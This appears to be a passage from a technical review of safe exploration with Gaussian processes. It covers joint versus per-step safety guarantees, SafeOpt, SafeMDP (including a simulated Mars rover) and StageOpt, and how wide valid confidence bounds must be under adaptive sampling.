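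| Safety check | Test function: rounds | Test function: prediction error | Injection system: rounds | Injection system: prediction error | Injection system: unsafe training points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of samples | 10.6 | 0.348 | 12.5 | 11.72 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive sampling | 31.4 | 0.243 | 94.9 | 11.54 | 6.1 |
| Borell–TIS bound | 59.1 | 0.162 | 131.1 | 11.07 | 7.8 |
| Both combined | 64.6 | 0.174 | 134.3 | 10.92 | 10.8 |

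The combined method completed 6 times as many rounds as fixed sampling on the test function and 11 times as many on the injection system. Much of this speedup is due to the slow baseline. Fixed sampling drew 409,600 paths per check on the test function and about 3.3 million on the injection system, whatever the tolerance, so that it would also decide difficult cases correctly. On the injection system, adaptive stopping alone increased the number of rounds by a factor of 7.6, and the inequality increased it by a further factor of 1.4. At a tolerance of 10%, where unsafe samples are common, the combined method was no faster on that system than adaptive sampling.

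Additional rounds helped much more on the test function than on the injection system. On the test function, the combined method halved the prediction error, and the share of the domain that the model correctly labelled safe or unsafe rose from 44% to 75%. On the injection system, eleven times as many rounds reduced the error by only 7%, and the share labelled correctly rose from 50% to 62%.

The comparison doesn't include the union bound, which needs no samples. For a path with five points and α = 0.1%, it requires a margin of at most 3.54 standard deviations at every point, while a single point requires 3.09. Meeting the larger requirement takes about 31% more data at a given margin, which may be worthwhile for a check that takes almost no time. The Borell–TIS bound is more useful for paths with many closely spaced points.

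The GP was evidently too confident about the injection system, and a better bound can't fix that. A tolerance of α = 0.1% permits an average of 0.13 unsafe paths in 134. The combined method collected 10.8 unsafe training points per run. Even if every unsafe path contributed five of those points, at least two paths per run were unsafe, about 16 times the permitted average. The inequality isn't the cause, because fixed sampling also exceeded its tolerance, and all four methods compute probabilities from the same kind of GP.

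### When the path itself is uncertain

An engine ramp follows a known curve through the inputs, and only the value of f along it is uncertain. Often, though, the learner can choose only the starting state, and the system's unknown dynamics determine the path from there. *Safe Active Learning for Gaussian Differential Equations* treats this case. The state x changes according to dx/dt = g(x), a GP models the unknown function g, and safety means that x stays within given limits.

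For each candidate starting state, the algorithm draws complete functions g from the posterior and integrates the differential equation for each one to get a trajectory. The estimated safety probability is the share of trajectories that stay within the limits at every time checked. Among the starting states that reach the required probability, the algorithm picks the one whose measured trajectory should be most informative about g.

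The algorithm has to sample complete functions because g is a single function and must have the same value whenever a simulated trajectory returns to the same state. Drawing an independent value at every time step would break this rule, and conditioning each draw on all the earlier ones quickly takes too much computation. The algorithm instead approximates a draw from the prior by a sum of random waves and adds a correction that fits it to the data. The result is an explicit function that the solver can evaluate anywhere.

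The first test was the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with two state variables. Both variables had to stay between −4 and 4 for three time units, and the learner began with one measured trajectory. It had a good model after two or three more measurements, much sooner than when starting states were chosen at random. It also learned faster which starting states were safe. Results were similar for a predator–prey model. Neither performance measure includes how often the learner's own trajectories broke the limits. The safety estimate also makes no allowance for sampling error. With 100 sampled functions, for example, it can only change in steps of 1%. It can also miss a violation that occurs between two checked times.

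### Predictive control: per step or over the whole run

Model predictive control uses the same kind of forecast to run a machine. The controller plans a short sequence of inputs with a model, applies the first one, and plans again from the resulting state. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) reviews controllers whose model is partly or wholly a GP. The review states the safety goal as a joint chance constraint over time, which requires that, with probability at least p, the limits hold at every step of the run. This constraint is hard to impose directly, so many controllers require only that each predicted step is safe with a given probability.

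In *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017) raced remote-controlled cars with a controller that updates every 20 milliseconds. They constrain each predicted state separately. To plan fast enough, they approximate every predicted state by a Gaussian distribution, which they acknowledge gives up strict guarantees.

Controllers of this kind can meet the risk limit at every step and still have a high risk over the whole run. At 20 milliseconds per step, one minute contains 3,000 steps. A 1% risk per step allows 30 unsafe steps on average, so it places no useful limit on the probability of at least one unsafe step. To keep the risk for the whole minute at 1%, the union bound requires β ≈ 4.5 instead of 2.33, and a longer run requires a larger β.

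The union bound can also overstate the risk. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes the usual replacement for a joint constraint, which is a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. This number is never smaller than the probability of at least one unsafe step, so limiting it also limits that probability. But if 1% of runs leave the safe region and each stays outside for 20 steps, the expected number is 0.2, twenty times the probability that a run leaves the safe region.

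The probability computed for each step can itself be wrong. Most controllers predict many steps ahead by repeating a one-step prediction, and they treat the model errors at different steps as independent. Scampicchio and colleagues warn that assuming independence can badly distort the predicted uncertainty. Suppose a model predicts how far a vehicle moves in each step, with an error of standard deviation 0.1. After 50 steps, the total error has a standard deviation of 0.71 if the errors are independent, but 5 if the error is the same at every step. GP errors are often similar from step to step, because the vehicle stays in a region where the same few data points determine the prediction.

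A system that is inside its limits now may still be unable to stay there. For example, a car may be on the track but travelling too fast to make the next bend. The controller then has no safe plan left, even though every step so far was safe. A property that control engineers call recursive feasibility rules this out. It means that if a safe plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step. One method in the review ensures this with a backup controller that can always bring the system to safety.

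### Fixing one region for the function

The approach that Scampicchio and colleagues call robust-in-probability accounts for the uncertainty about the function only once. It first constructs a set G(x, u) of possible values for the unknown part of the dynamics g, at every state x and control input u, such that

P(g(x, u) ∈ G(x, u) for all x and u) ≥ p.

It then designs a controller that keeps the system safe for every function inside this region. If the true function g is inside, the run is safe at every step, so the probability of a safe run is at least p. Because g stays the same throughout the run, this bound doesn't depend on the number of steps or the correlation between errors.

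Random disturbances are different because a new one occurs at every step. If they are Gaussian, they have no upper limit, and no controller can withstand all of them. The argument therefore requires disturbances to be bounded or accounted for separately. Some controllers apply the same idea at each step, assuming that each model error lies within a high-probability range of the GP. Scampicchio and colleagues consider this reliable only one step ahead, because it doesn't establish how likely the whole function is to stay within those ranges.

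The drawback of the robust approach is that the region is wide. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, measured this in a simulation with two state variables and one control input. They drew the true dynamics from the GP prior, so the model was correct by construction, and gave the learner 100 noise-free measurements. They computed the starting states from which some control keeps the system within its limits, whichever function in the region is the true one. They chose the width β either with the mean version of the Borell–TIS inequality or by sampling functions and taking a quantile of their largest standardised errors.

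| Allowed failure probability | β from Borell–TIS | β from sampling | Safe states found with Borell–TIS | Safe states found with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.48 | 4.26 | 69.8% | 78.8% |
| 10% | 6.45 | 4.73 | 63.0% | 74.6% |
| 1% | 7.33 | 5.32 | 54.5% | 70.9% |
| 0.1% | 8.02 | 5.63 | 48.7% | 68.3% |

At a failure probability of 10%, a width of 2.15 would be enough to cover the two-dimensional velocity at one state and one control. Covering the velocity at all states and controls at once takes a width of 4.73 with sampling and 6.45 with the inequality. The inequality is very cautious here, since even with an allowed failure probability of 50%, its region contained the true function 99.7% of the time. The sharper median version that Tebbe and colleagues use would give a width of about 5.5 at 10%, still well above the sampled width.

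The inequality is looser here than on a short path because it allows the largest error to vary as much as a single Gaussian error. Over a large region, the largest error is the maximum over many nearly independent places, so it varies much less. Lowering the failure probability from 50% to 0.1% raises the sampled width by 1.37, whereas the median version of the inequality would add 3.09. However, the sampled width's guarantee covers only the grid of states and controls used in the computation, while the inequality also covers the points in between.

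## SafeOpt and SafeMDP: bounds that hold at every input and in every round

Like the robust controllers of the previous section, SafeOpt requires the true function to lie inside a constructed region, but it recomputes this region after every measurement, so its guarantee must cover every round as well as every input. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents the algorithm for problems such as choosing electrical stimulation patterns after a spinal cord injury, where a bad pattern can be painful. The learner must maximise the safety function f itself, without ever running an input x with f(x) below h.

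### One round of SafeOpt

SafeOpt works on a finite set of inputs, such as a grid. Each round has six steps.

1. For every input x, compute the GP interval from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x).
2. Intersect it with the intervals for x from all earlier rounds. The ends of the intersection are the lower bound l(x) and the upper bound u(x). (For the initial safe inputs, the first interval runs from h upwards.)
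3. Update the safe set. An input x′ belongs to it if some input x in the previous safe set satisfies l(x) − L · distance(x, x′) ≥ h, where L is the global Lipschitz constant.
4. Find the expanders. A safe input is an expander if step 3 would certify at least one new input with u(x) in place of l(x).
5. Find the maximisers, which are the safe inputs whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set.
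6. Among the expanders and maximisers, run the input with the widest interval, u(x) − l(x), and add the measurement to the data.

For example, take five settings in a row, one unit apart, with h = 0 and L = 1. Only settings 2, 3 and 4 are in the safe set.

| Safe setting | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width | Expander? | Maximiser? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | no | no |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 | no | yes |
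| 4 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 | yes | yes |

SafeOpt runs setting 4. If the new data raise that setting's lower bound to at least 1, setting 5 joins the safe set. A learner that measures the most uncertain safe setting would instead run setting 2, which has the widest interval. SafeOpt skips setting 2 because even its upper bound is too low to certify setting 1 as safe or to beat setting 3.

### One event for the whole run

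SafeOpt's guarantees all follow from one joint event:

P(l(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ u(x) for all inputs x in all rounds) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here f is fixed and the probability is over the noise. Sui and colleagues take β from Srinivas and colleagues, assuming a bound on f's RKHS norm and bounded noise. Their lemma puts "for all" inputs and rounds before "with probability at least 1 − δ", so a reader could mistake it for a pointwise guarantee. The safety proof needs the joint version, which Fiedler and colleagues state explicitly.

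Suppose the event occurs, and let x′ be any input in the safe set. If x′ is one of the initial inputs, it is safe by assumption. Otherwise step 3 certified it from some input x, and

h ≤ l(x) − L · distance(x, x′) ≤ f(x) − L · distance(x, x′) ≤ f(x′).

The first inequality is the test in step 3, the second holds because the lower bound is correct, and the third is the Lipschitz assumption. These steps add no further chance of failure, so the learner doesn't have to divide δ among its queries. The argument also covers certified inputs that the learner never runs, so an engineer can release the final safe set for general use, which a per-query guarantee does not allow.

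### Why checking each query separately fails for a fixed function

The proof for safe active learning relies on f being random. If f is fixed, only the computed lower bound is random. A pointwise guarantee limits the probability that noise pushes this bound above f(x) at an input chosen in advance. But the learner chooses its input after seeing the noisy data, and the safety test is more likely to accept inputs whose bounds the noise has pushed up.

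Suppose 20 settings lie just outside the safe region in different directions, each with f slightly below h. Each one's lower bound is too high with probability 5%. A learner that picks one of the 20 in advance, and runs it only if it passes the test, runs an unsafe setting at most 5% of the time. A learner that runs whichever setting passes makes a mistake if any of the 20 bounds is wrong, which happens 64% of the time if the errors are independent. SafeOpt would often run such a setting soon after certifying it, because settings at the edge of the safe set tend to have wide intervals.

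The joint event removes this problem. If the Lipschitz constant is correct, the learner can run an unsafe input only when at least one lower bound is wrong, so

P(the learner ever runs an unsafe input) ≤ P(some lower bound is wrong in some round) ≤ δ.

The middle probability covers all inputs, so it doesn't matter which input the learner picks. The bounds that Fiedler and colleagues review are valid for any rule that chooses inputs based on past data.

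### Why intersecting intervals requires validity in every round

Intersecting the intervals keeps the highest lower bound computed for each input. If noise pushes a lower bound above f(x) once, no later measurement can lower it. The intersection after 100 rounds therefore contains f(x) only if all 100 intervals do.

If a learner measures one input repeatedly and recomputes the ordinary 95% interval for the mean after each measurement, each interval is correct with probability 95%. But all of the first 100 are correct in only about 63% of runs. In the other 37%, the intersection of the intervals permanently excludes the true value. With enough further measurements at that input, the intersection becomes empty, which reveals the mistake. SafeOpt has no step for handling an empty intersection, and by then the learner may already have run unsafe inputs.

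If the joint event occurs, every interval contains the true value, so their intersection does too. Intersecting the intervals also ensures that the safe set never shrinks and that no interval widens, and the convergence proof uses both facts. In their practical version, Berkenkamp and colleagues use only the current interval and certify inputs directly from the GP's lower bound. They prove that this version is still safe with a valid β, but not that it explores everything within reach.

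### How many rounds SafeOpt needs

A safe learner cannot always find the best safe input, because unsafe inputs may separate that input from the starting point. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best input that a learner can reach safely. Let R(ε) be the set of inputs that a learner can certify as safe by repeating step 3 from the initial safe set, if it knows f only to within ε at each safe input. R(0) is the corresponding set for a learner that knows f exactly at each safe input.

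With probability at least 1 − δ, every query is safe, and after at most t* rounds the safe input with the highest lower bound has a value within ε of the maximum over R(ε). The number t* is the smallest t for which

t / (β²γ) ≥ C(|R(0)| + 1) / ε², with C = 8 / log(1 + 1/s²).

β and γ are the confidence width and the information gain at round t, |R(0)| is the number of inputs in R(0), and s is the noise standard deviation. The formula applies to kernels with a prior standard deviation of at most 1. The proof divides the run into stages within which the safe set doesn't change.

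1. During a stage, no new expanders or maximisers appear, so the width of the interval at the chosen input never increases.
2. Each interval is at most 2βσ(x) wide. The information gain limits the sum of σ²(x) over the queries, so the squared widths of n successive queries add up to at most Cβ²γ. The last width is the smallest, so it is at most β√(Cγ/n).
3. After Cβ²γ/ε² rounds, this width has fallen to ε. Suppose an input of R(ε) is still missing from the safe set. Then there is a safe input x for which f(x) − ε is high enough to certify a new input. This x is an expander, so its interval is at most ε wide and its lower bound is at least f(x) − ε. Step 3 therefore certifies the new input, and the stage ends.
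4. Each expansion adds at least one input, so there are at most |R(0)| expansions. The extra 1 in the formula allows for a final stage in which the learner locates the maximum.

Halving ε or doubling β quadruples the number of rounds if the other terms are fixed. Rough functions need more rounds because they have a larger γ. It appears directly in the formula, and a valid β usually grows with it.

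The guaranteed number of rounds is very large. For s = 0.1, B = 2, γ = 20 and δ = 5%, one formula given by Fiedler and colleagues yields β = 8.8. With ε = 0.2, each stage may then take about 67,000 rounds, so the total for 1,000 reachable inputs is about 67 million, even if β and γ stop growing. The bound is this large because it allows for a run in which every stage adds only one input. It also depends on the grid, since halving the grid spacing in two dimensions makes |R(0)| about four times as large, although f is the same.

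Sui and colleagues saw useful progress much sooner. They drew 100 functions from a GP on a grid of 2,500 inputs and ran SafeOpt for 100 rounds from each of 100 safe starting points per function. On average, it found better inputs than a variant that always ran the safe input with the highest upper bound. That variant sometimes skipped low-valued inputs at the edge of the safe set and got stuck at a local maximum. Both methods very rarely ran unsafe inputs, unlike an algorithm without a safety constraint. However, Fiedler and colleagues infer from the description that these experiments used a heuristic β, which would mean the experiments don't test the theorem.

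### What a smaller δ changes

The failure probability δ affects the number of rounds only through β, which depends on the logarithm of 1/δ. In the example above, reducing δ from 5% to 0.1% raises β from 8.8 to 9.3, which requires only about 13% more rounds.

A smaller δ doesn't change which inputs SafeOpt can reach. If a good setting lies beyond an unsafe gap too wide for step 3, SafeOpt cannot certify it at any δ. A smaller δ also doesn't protect against wrong assumptions, because the probability is only over the noise. If the true function is steeper than L or has a norm above B, violations may be much more frequent than δ allows. Finally, δ doesn't limit the number of violations in a failed run, and one wrong bound can lead to many unsafe queries.

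### SafeMDP: exploring with a way back

SafeOpt can switch from any setting to any other, but a vehicle has to travel between places and may get stuck. For example, a rover can drive into a crater whose walls are too steep to climb. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extends SafeOpt to this problem. A Markov decision process consists of states and of actions that move an agent between them. In this paper, the agent knows where each action leads, but not which states are safe.

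SafeMDP certifies states with SafeOpt's rule, but a certified state becomes available to the agent only if one action leads there from a state that was already available and a path through certified states leads back. Among the available states, the algorithm finds the expanders and picks the one with the widest interval. The agent then takes the shortest safe path to that state and takes a measurement there. SafeMDP doesn't use maximisers, because the aim is only to explore.

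When the agent enters a state, it relies on every state along the way back being safe, including states it may never have measured. The joint event covers every route through the certified states. Pointwise guarantees for each state would not be enough, because the risks can add up along the way. A path guarantee could cover one planned return, but the agent replans after every measurement and may later take a different route. Since the certified set never shrinks, a way back that existed when the agent entered a state remains available.

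With probability at least 1 − δ, every state on the agent's route is safe, including those it only passes through. The limit on the number of measurements has the same form as for SafeOpt, without the final stage for locating a maximum. Once the agent has taken that many measurements, the available set contains every state that it can safely reach and return from, given knowledge of f to within ε. The limit doesn't count movements, and the agent may move many times between two measurements.

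### A rover on Mars terrain

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP by simulating a rover on a real height map of Mars. The area measured 120 by 70 metres and had a hill in one corner and a crater in another. Each of the 8,400 states was a square metre, and the rover could move to any of the four neighbouring squares. It could climb slopes of up to 30°, but the researchers set the safety threshold at 25°, a rise of 47 centimetres per metre.

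The GP modelled ground height, with a lengthscale of 14.5 metres and a noise standard deviation of 7.5 centimetres. The safety function was the height difference between two neighbouring squares, so moving between them could be safe downhill but unsafe uphill. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until it attempted an unsafe move.

| Method | Outcome |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | No unsafe move; explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
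| SafeMDP without expanders | No unsafe move; explored only a small part of the area |
| No requirement of a way back | Soon reached a state with no safe path to the next target |
| No safety constraint | Crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The comparison shows that the rover needed both the safety test and the requirement to have a way back. Without expanders, the rover measured the most uncertain safe move, as in safe active learning, and many of these measurements did not enlarge the safe set.

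The experiment is weaker evidence for the joint guarantee because Turchetta and colleagues did not use the β from their theorem. They considered it too conservative and instead chose a constant meant to guarantee safety per iteration. They set it to 2, which in their formula gives a width of √2 (about 1.41) standard deviations, although Fiedler and colleagues read it as a width of 2. Under the random-function reading, the pointwise failure probability is 7.9% for the smaller width and 2.3% for the larger. Neither probability gives a useful limit on the risk of the whole run of 525 iterations. Turchetta and colleagues also tuned the kernel parameters for both safety and good exploration, and the comparison covers only one map.

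### Several constraints at once

A machine often has more than one safety constraint. Berkenkamp and colleagues treat each constraint's index as an additional input, so that one GP describes the performance and all the safety functions. The joint event then covers every setting, every function and every round. A setting enters the safe set only if it passes the test for every constraint.

Adding constraints does not require dividing δ among them, but it still increases β. With one performance function and two constraints, each trial yields three measurements, so β and the limit on the number of rounds depend on the information gain from three times as many measurements. All three measurements come from the same setting, so the learner cannot choose their inputs independently, and the limit is therefore based on more information than the learner can collect.

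The same construction covers conditions that the learner does not control, such as a robot's battery level. Berkenkamp and colleagues include the condition as an input to the GP, which gives one guarantee for all conditions together. If an engineer ran a separate copy of the algorithm for each condition, each copy would have its own failure probability. The joint guarantee requires the assumption that the learner knows at least one safe setting for every condition that occurs.

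### StageOpt: expand first, optimise later

SafeOpt compares the widths of intervals to decide whether to expand the safe set or look for the maximum. This comparison can be misleading when there are several functions. If performance varies ten times as much as the safety function, its intervals will usually be wider, and the learner may neglect expansion. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) separates the two tasks. Its algorithm, StageOpt, first measures only expanders, then searches the resulting safe set with an ordinary optimization method. StageOpt uses the same kind of joint bounds as SafeOpt, so the safety argument is unchanged.

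The tests of StageOpt used random functions over a grid of 625 inputs, with safety functions a tenth as large as the performance function. In runs of 100 rounds, StageOpt's safe set grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's, and StageOpt found good inputs sooner.

Sui and colleagues also compared both algorithms with a method that checks only the safety of each step. They allowed this method a failure probability of 10% for the whole run, or 0.1% per step, and it explored too cautiously to find the best input. The per-step limit corresponds to β = 3.09, whereas a union bound over all 625 inputs and 100 rounds requires β = 4.66. With valid confidence widths, StageOpt would therefore have had the stricter safety test, so its advantage doesn't show that a joint guarantee is less restrictive. The advantage could come from a smaller β in practice or from the expanders, since the other method has no rule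 for enlarging its safe set.

Sui and colleagues also used StageOpt to choose stimulation patterns to help a person with tetraplegia grip objects, in 564 trials over ten weeks. After 300 to 400 trials, the physicians were confident that StageOpt had found the whole safe region, and after about 400 its patterns clearly outperformed their own best choice. None of the patterns was unsafe. If the trials were independent, this would put the violation rate for this patient below about 0.5% per trial with 95% confidence, but a rate close to that limit would still make at least one violation likely in 564 trials.

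## How wide a valid confidence bound has to be

The safety proofs of SafeOpt and SafeMDP require a confidence width β that is valid for every f with RKHS norm at most B, at every input and in every round, however the learner picks its inputs. For one plausible set of values, the oldest formula for such a β gives 472 posterior standard deviations, while newer ones give about 5. The oldest formula therefore requires about 8,000 times as much data for a given margin. The formulas below assume a kernel scaled so that the prior standard deviation is at most 1.

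### The formula behind SafeOpt and SafeMDP

Srinivas and colleagues prove the joint event for

β = √(2B² + 300 γ ln³(t/δ)),

where t is the round. They print the squared width, and their B limits the squared norm, so in their paper and in that of Turchetta and colleagues the formula reads 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ). The noise must never exceed s, the noise standard deviation in the GP.

With B = 1, γ = 5, t = 10 and δ = 5%, this gives β = 472. Nearly all of it comes from the noise term, and doubling B changes β by less than 0.01. Part of the noise term comes from rounding up, since a width of about 74 would satisfy the conditions in the last step of the proof.

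For the simulated Mars rover, the prior standard deviation for height was 10 metres and the measurement noise was 7.5 centimetres, so a single measurement already gives 4.9 units of information. By round 525, β is therefore above 1,000 for δ = 5%. A step onto a square of equal height is 47 centimetres from the safety threshold, and to certify it the model would need a posterior standard deviation below half a millimetre.

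### Separating shrinkage from noise

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, prove a much smaller width:

β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

The noise may be unbounded but must be sub-Gaussian, with tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. With R = 1 and the other values as before, β is 5.2. The bound holds for all inputs and all rounds at once, and the number of inputs does not appear in it. An earlier bound by Maillard (2016) has a similar form but covers only one fixed input.

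The two terms cover different errors in the posterior mean. Even without noise, the GP formula pulls the mean towards zero, and this shrinkage error is at most Bσ(x). In the example from the first section, with one measurement at an input where f is −1, B is 4 and σ(x) is 0.093, so the bound is 0.37. The actual shrinkage is 0.14. The other term covers the error from measurement noise, which enters the mean through the GP's weights.

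### Why a determinant appears

The noise is the difficult part because the learner's later inputs depend on earlier noise. Chowdhury and Gopalan's proof handles this dependence without a union bound over inputs or rounds. For R = 1 and a GP noise variance of 1, the proof is as follows.

1. Take any function g. In each round, compute the factor exp(εᵢ g(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)²/2), where εᵢ is the noise. The learner picks xᵢ before this noise occurs, so the expected value of the factor is at most 1, whatever rule the learner uses. The running product of these factors starts at 1 and has no upward drift.
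2. Average the product over functions g drawn from the GP prior. The average is a Gaussian integral with the value det(I + K)^(−1/2) · exp(½ εᵀK(K + I)⁻¹ε), where K holds the covariances among the measured inputs.
3. A non-negative process that starts at 1 and has no upward drift ever exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms gives, in all rounds at once and with probability at least 1 − δ, εᵀK(K + I)⁻¹ε ≤ ln det(I + K) + 2 ln(1/δ).
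4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the noise error of the mean at any input x is at most σ(x) times the square root of the left-hand side.

The determinant comes from averaging over g in step 2. Its logarithm is twice the information in the measurements, so replacing that information with its maximum γ gives the formula above. The extra 1 under the root arises because Chowdhury and Gopalan raise the GP's noise variance to 1 + 2/T for a run of T rounds, to avoid the problem that repeated measurements at one input make K singular.

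### Using the information actually collected

There is no need to replace the determinant by γ, since the learner can compute it from its own inputs. Fiedler and colleagues derive such a width from the doctoral thesis of Abbasi-Yadkori (2013). If J is the information in the measurements so far, ½ ln det(I + K/s²), then

β = B + (R/s)√(2(J + ln(1/δ))).

(Their printed formula is missing a square root on the determinant, as the identity printed below it shows.) Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe had published a similar width in 2021. The 2021 width equals this one when the GP's noise variance s² is at most 1. For larger s², it adds n ln s² to the expression 2(J + ln(1/δ)) under the square root, where n is the number of measurements.

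Using J instead of γ can save a lot of data. In the quadrotor example of the first section, eleven measurements at one input contain 2.1 units of information, while eleven widely spaced ones contain 10.9. With B = 1, R = s and δ = 5%, the width is 4.2 for the first set. A learner that had to assume the maximum information would use a width of 6.3 and need 2.2 times as much data at a given margin. It would also have to compute γ, which requires finding the most informative set of inputs, an NP-hard problem. Srinivas and colleagues show that always picking the input with the largest standard deviation gains at least 63% of the maximum information. Dividing the information gained this way by 0.63 therefore gives a valid upper limit on γ.

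Confidence widths from different papers are comparable only if their GP models use the same noise variance. Suppose the true noise has R = 0.1, B = 1, δ = 0.05, and the learner measures one input 100 times.

| GP noise variance s² | Width β | Posterior standard deviation | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 (2017 formula, with J in place of γ) | 1.4 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 (determinant formula) | 4.9 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

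The smaller β gives the wider interval. With a noise variance of 1, the GP shrinks the readings far more than necessary for such precise data, and the shrinkage term Bσ(x) is ten times as large.

Mixing the conventions makes the bound invalid. In their experiments, Chowdhury and Gopalan set the GP's noise variance to R² but kept the factor R in front of the square root instead of replacing it with R/s = 1. They set R² to 1% of the function's range, so for a range of 4 their noise term was a fifth of its correct size. They were measuring how quickly their algorithm found good inputs, so no safety claim depended on the bound.

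### What B, δ and γ cost

The table uses the 2017 formula to show which assumption greatly increases the amount of data needed. It sets R = 1 and starts from γ = 5 and δ = 5%. The amounts of data are relative to the first row and assume the same margin.

| Change | β for B = 10 | Data | β for B = 1 | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 1 | 5.2 | 1 |
| δ reduced to 0.1% | 15.1 | 1.12 | 6.1 | 1.35 |
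| γ doubled | 15.3 | 1.15 | 6.3 | 1.44 |
| B doubled | 24.2 | 2.90 | 6.2 | 1.42 |

With B = 10, making the failure probability δ fifty times smaller requires 12% more data, while doubling B, as an engineer unsure of its value might do for safety, requires almost three times as much data. B hardly mattered in the older formula because the noise term was so large. Now that the noise term is small, the result depends mainly on B, which is the assumption engineers find hardest to justify.

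Even with B = 0 and no data, the determinant formula gives β = 2.4 at δ = 5%, which is more than the constant β = 2 that many experiments use.

### Does the width have to grow with γ?

The confidence bound widens as measurements accumulate, because the information gain γ grows. This growth raises SafeOpt's limit on the number of rounds in two ways, since the limit contains β²γ and β² itself grows in proportion to γ. With the Matérn kernel from the quadrotor experiments and two gains to tune, γ can grow like n^0.4, up to logarithmic factors. The ratio t/(β²γ) then grows only like t^0.2. Because this ratio must exceed a constant divided by ε², halving ε multiplies the limit by 4⁵, or 1,024. If β grew only logarithmically, the factor would be about 10. With three gains, γ can grow like √n and the ratio may not grow at all, so the limit exists only because SafeOpt's grid is finite.

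Ordinary optimisation has the same difficulty. The GP-UCB algorithm always measures the input with the highest upper bound. It is judged by its regret, which is the total amount by which the values at its measured inputs fall short of the best value. Whitehouse, Ramdas and Wu (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, note that the 2017 width improved the regret bounds only by logarithmic factors. For some kernels, the bound still allowed regret to grow as fast as the number of rounds. They remove this problem for Matérn kernels by raising the GP's noise variance with the length of the run, which slows the growth of γ.

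Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021) therefore posed the open problem of whether a term that grows only like a power of log n can replace the √γ in the width. Lattimore (2023) showed that it cannot in a version of the problem where measurement is continuous in time. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) describes the gap this result left. In Lattimore's result, the estimation error occurred in a direction that did not correspond to the value of f at any input, and the domain grew with n. Simulations suggested that a power of log n is also not enough for separate measurements, but there was no proof.

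### How adaptive sampling can mislead the model

Hu and Simchi-Levi give the proof for one constructed kernel. A simplified version of their idea shows how the error arises. Each input has two parts, a number a between −1 and 1 and a place b. In the model, f is a slope times a, plus a separate height for each place. The slope and each height have prior standard deviation 1, and the noise also has standard deviation 1. The true f is zero everywhere.

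The learner measures each of 100 places twice. Because f is zero, every reading is pure noise. The learner sets a to 0 for the first reading and to −0.12 times that reading for the second. If the first reading is 1, the model attributes half of it to real height and predicts a second reading of about 0.5. The second reading averages 0, and the model fits part of the shortfall as an effect of the lower a, which means a positive slope. If the first reading is −1, the learner raises a slightly, the second reading is higher than predicted on average, and the fitted slope is again positive.

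Each place contributes a small error, but on average these errors have the same sign. At an input fixed before the experiment, with a = 1 and b at one of the measured places, the posterior mean is on average 2.2 standard deviations too high. A lower bound with β = 1.645 therefore lies above the true value in about 80% of runs instead of the intended 5%. With 400 places and half the adjustment of a, the average error is 4.5 standard deviations. Four times as many places give four times as much information and twice the error, so the error grows like √γ. In this example, the noise term from the determinant formula grows at the right rate but is larger than necessary. For 100 places it is 10.8, about five times the average error.

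Hu and Simchi-Levi replace the separate heights with a periodic function of b. Their kernel is the sum of a linear kernel in a and a periodic kernel in b, whose roughness depends on a parameter p > ½. The true function is −Ba, and the learner subtracts it from the readings to recover the noise. The learner passes 20 times over n/20 equally spaced values of b, each time setting a from a weighted sum of the past noise. The values of a are scaled so that the posterior standard deviation at the test input a = 1, b = 0 does not vanish as n grows.

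For large enough n, with probability at least 6/11, the error at this test input is at least a constant times B + (R/s)√γ posterior standard deviations. No smaller β is valid for δ up to 50%. To bring in δ, they consider repeated measurements at one input, where the error is Gaussian and β must be at least of order (R/s)√(ln(1/δ)). Together with the known upper bound, this shows that for δ up to 25% the smallest valid width for their kernel is of order

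B + (R/s)√(γ + ln(1/δ)).

For p = 1, γ grows like √n, so taking sixteen times as many measurements doubles the noise term. In their example, any β computed from the data that gives coverage 1 − δ must also be this large with probability at least 6/11 − δ.

When the function is treated as fixed, adaptive sampling alone can make the √γ term necessary, even for a pointwise guarantee. The test input is fixed before the first measurement, so the term does not come from requiring the bound to hold over a whole region.

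This is consistent with the result for safe active learning, where a pointwise width holds for any sampling rule if f is random. The sampling rule here misleads the model only because it happens to suit the true function. In the simplified example, f is zero, so first readings are pure noise. When f is drawn from the prior, on average half of each first reading is real height, so the second reading falls back by the amount the model predicts and no false slope appears. A bound for a fixed f has to allow for an unlucky match between rule and function, while a bound for a random f averages over such matches.

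### Inputs chosen without looking at the results

If the learner fixes all its inputs before measuring anything, the noise error at x is a sum of noise terms with fixed weights. Its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation (R/s)σ(x). A valid lower bound at one input needs only β = B + (R/s)√(2 ln(1/δ)), which does not involve γ. For 1,000 inputs at once, a union bound replaces 1/δ with 1,000/δ. Hu and Simchi-Levi note that, given some regularity of the kernel, the width for a whole continuous region grows only logarithmically with n.

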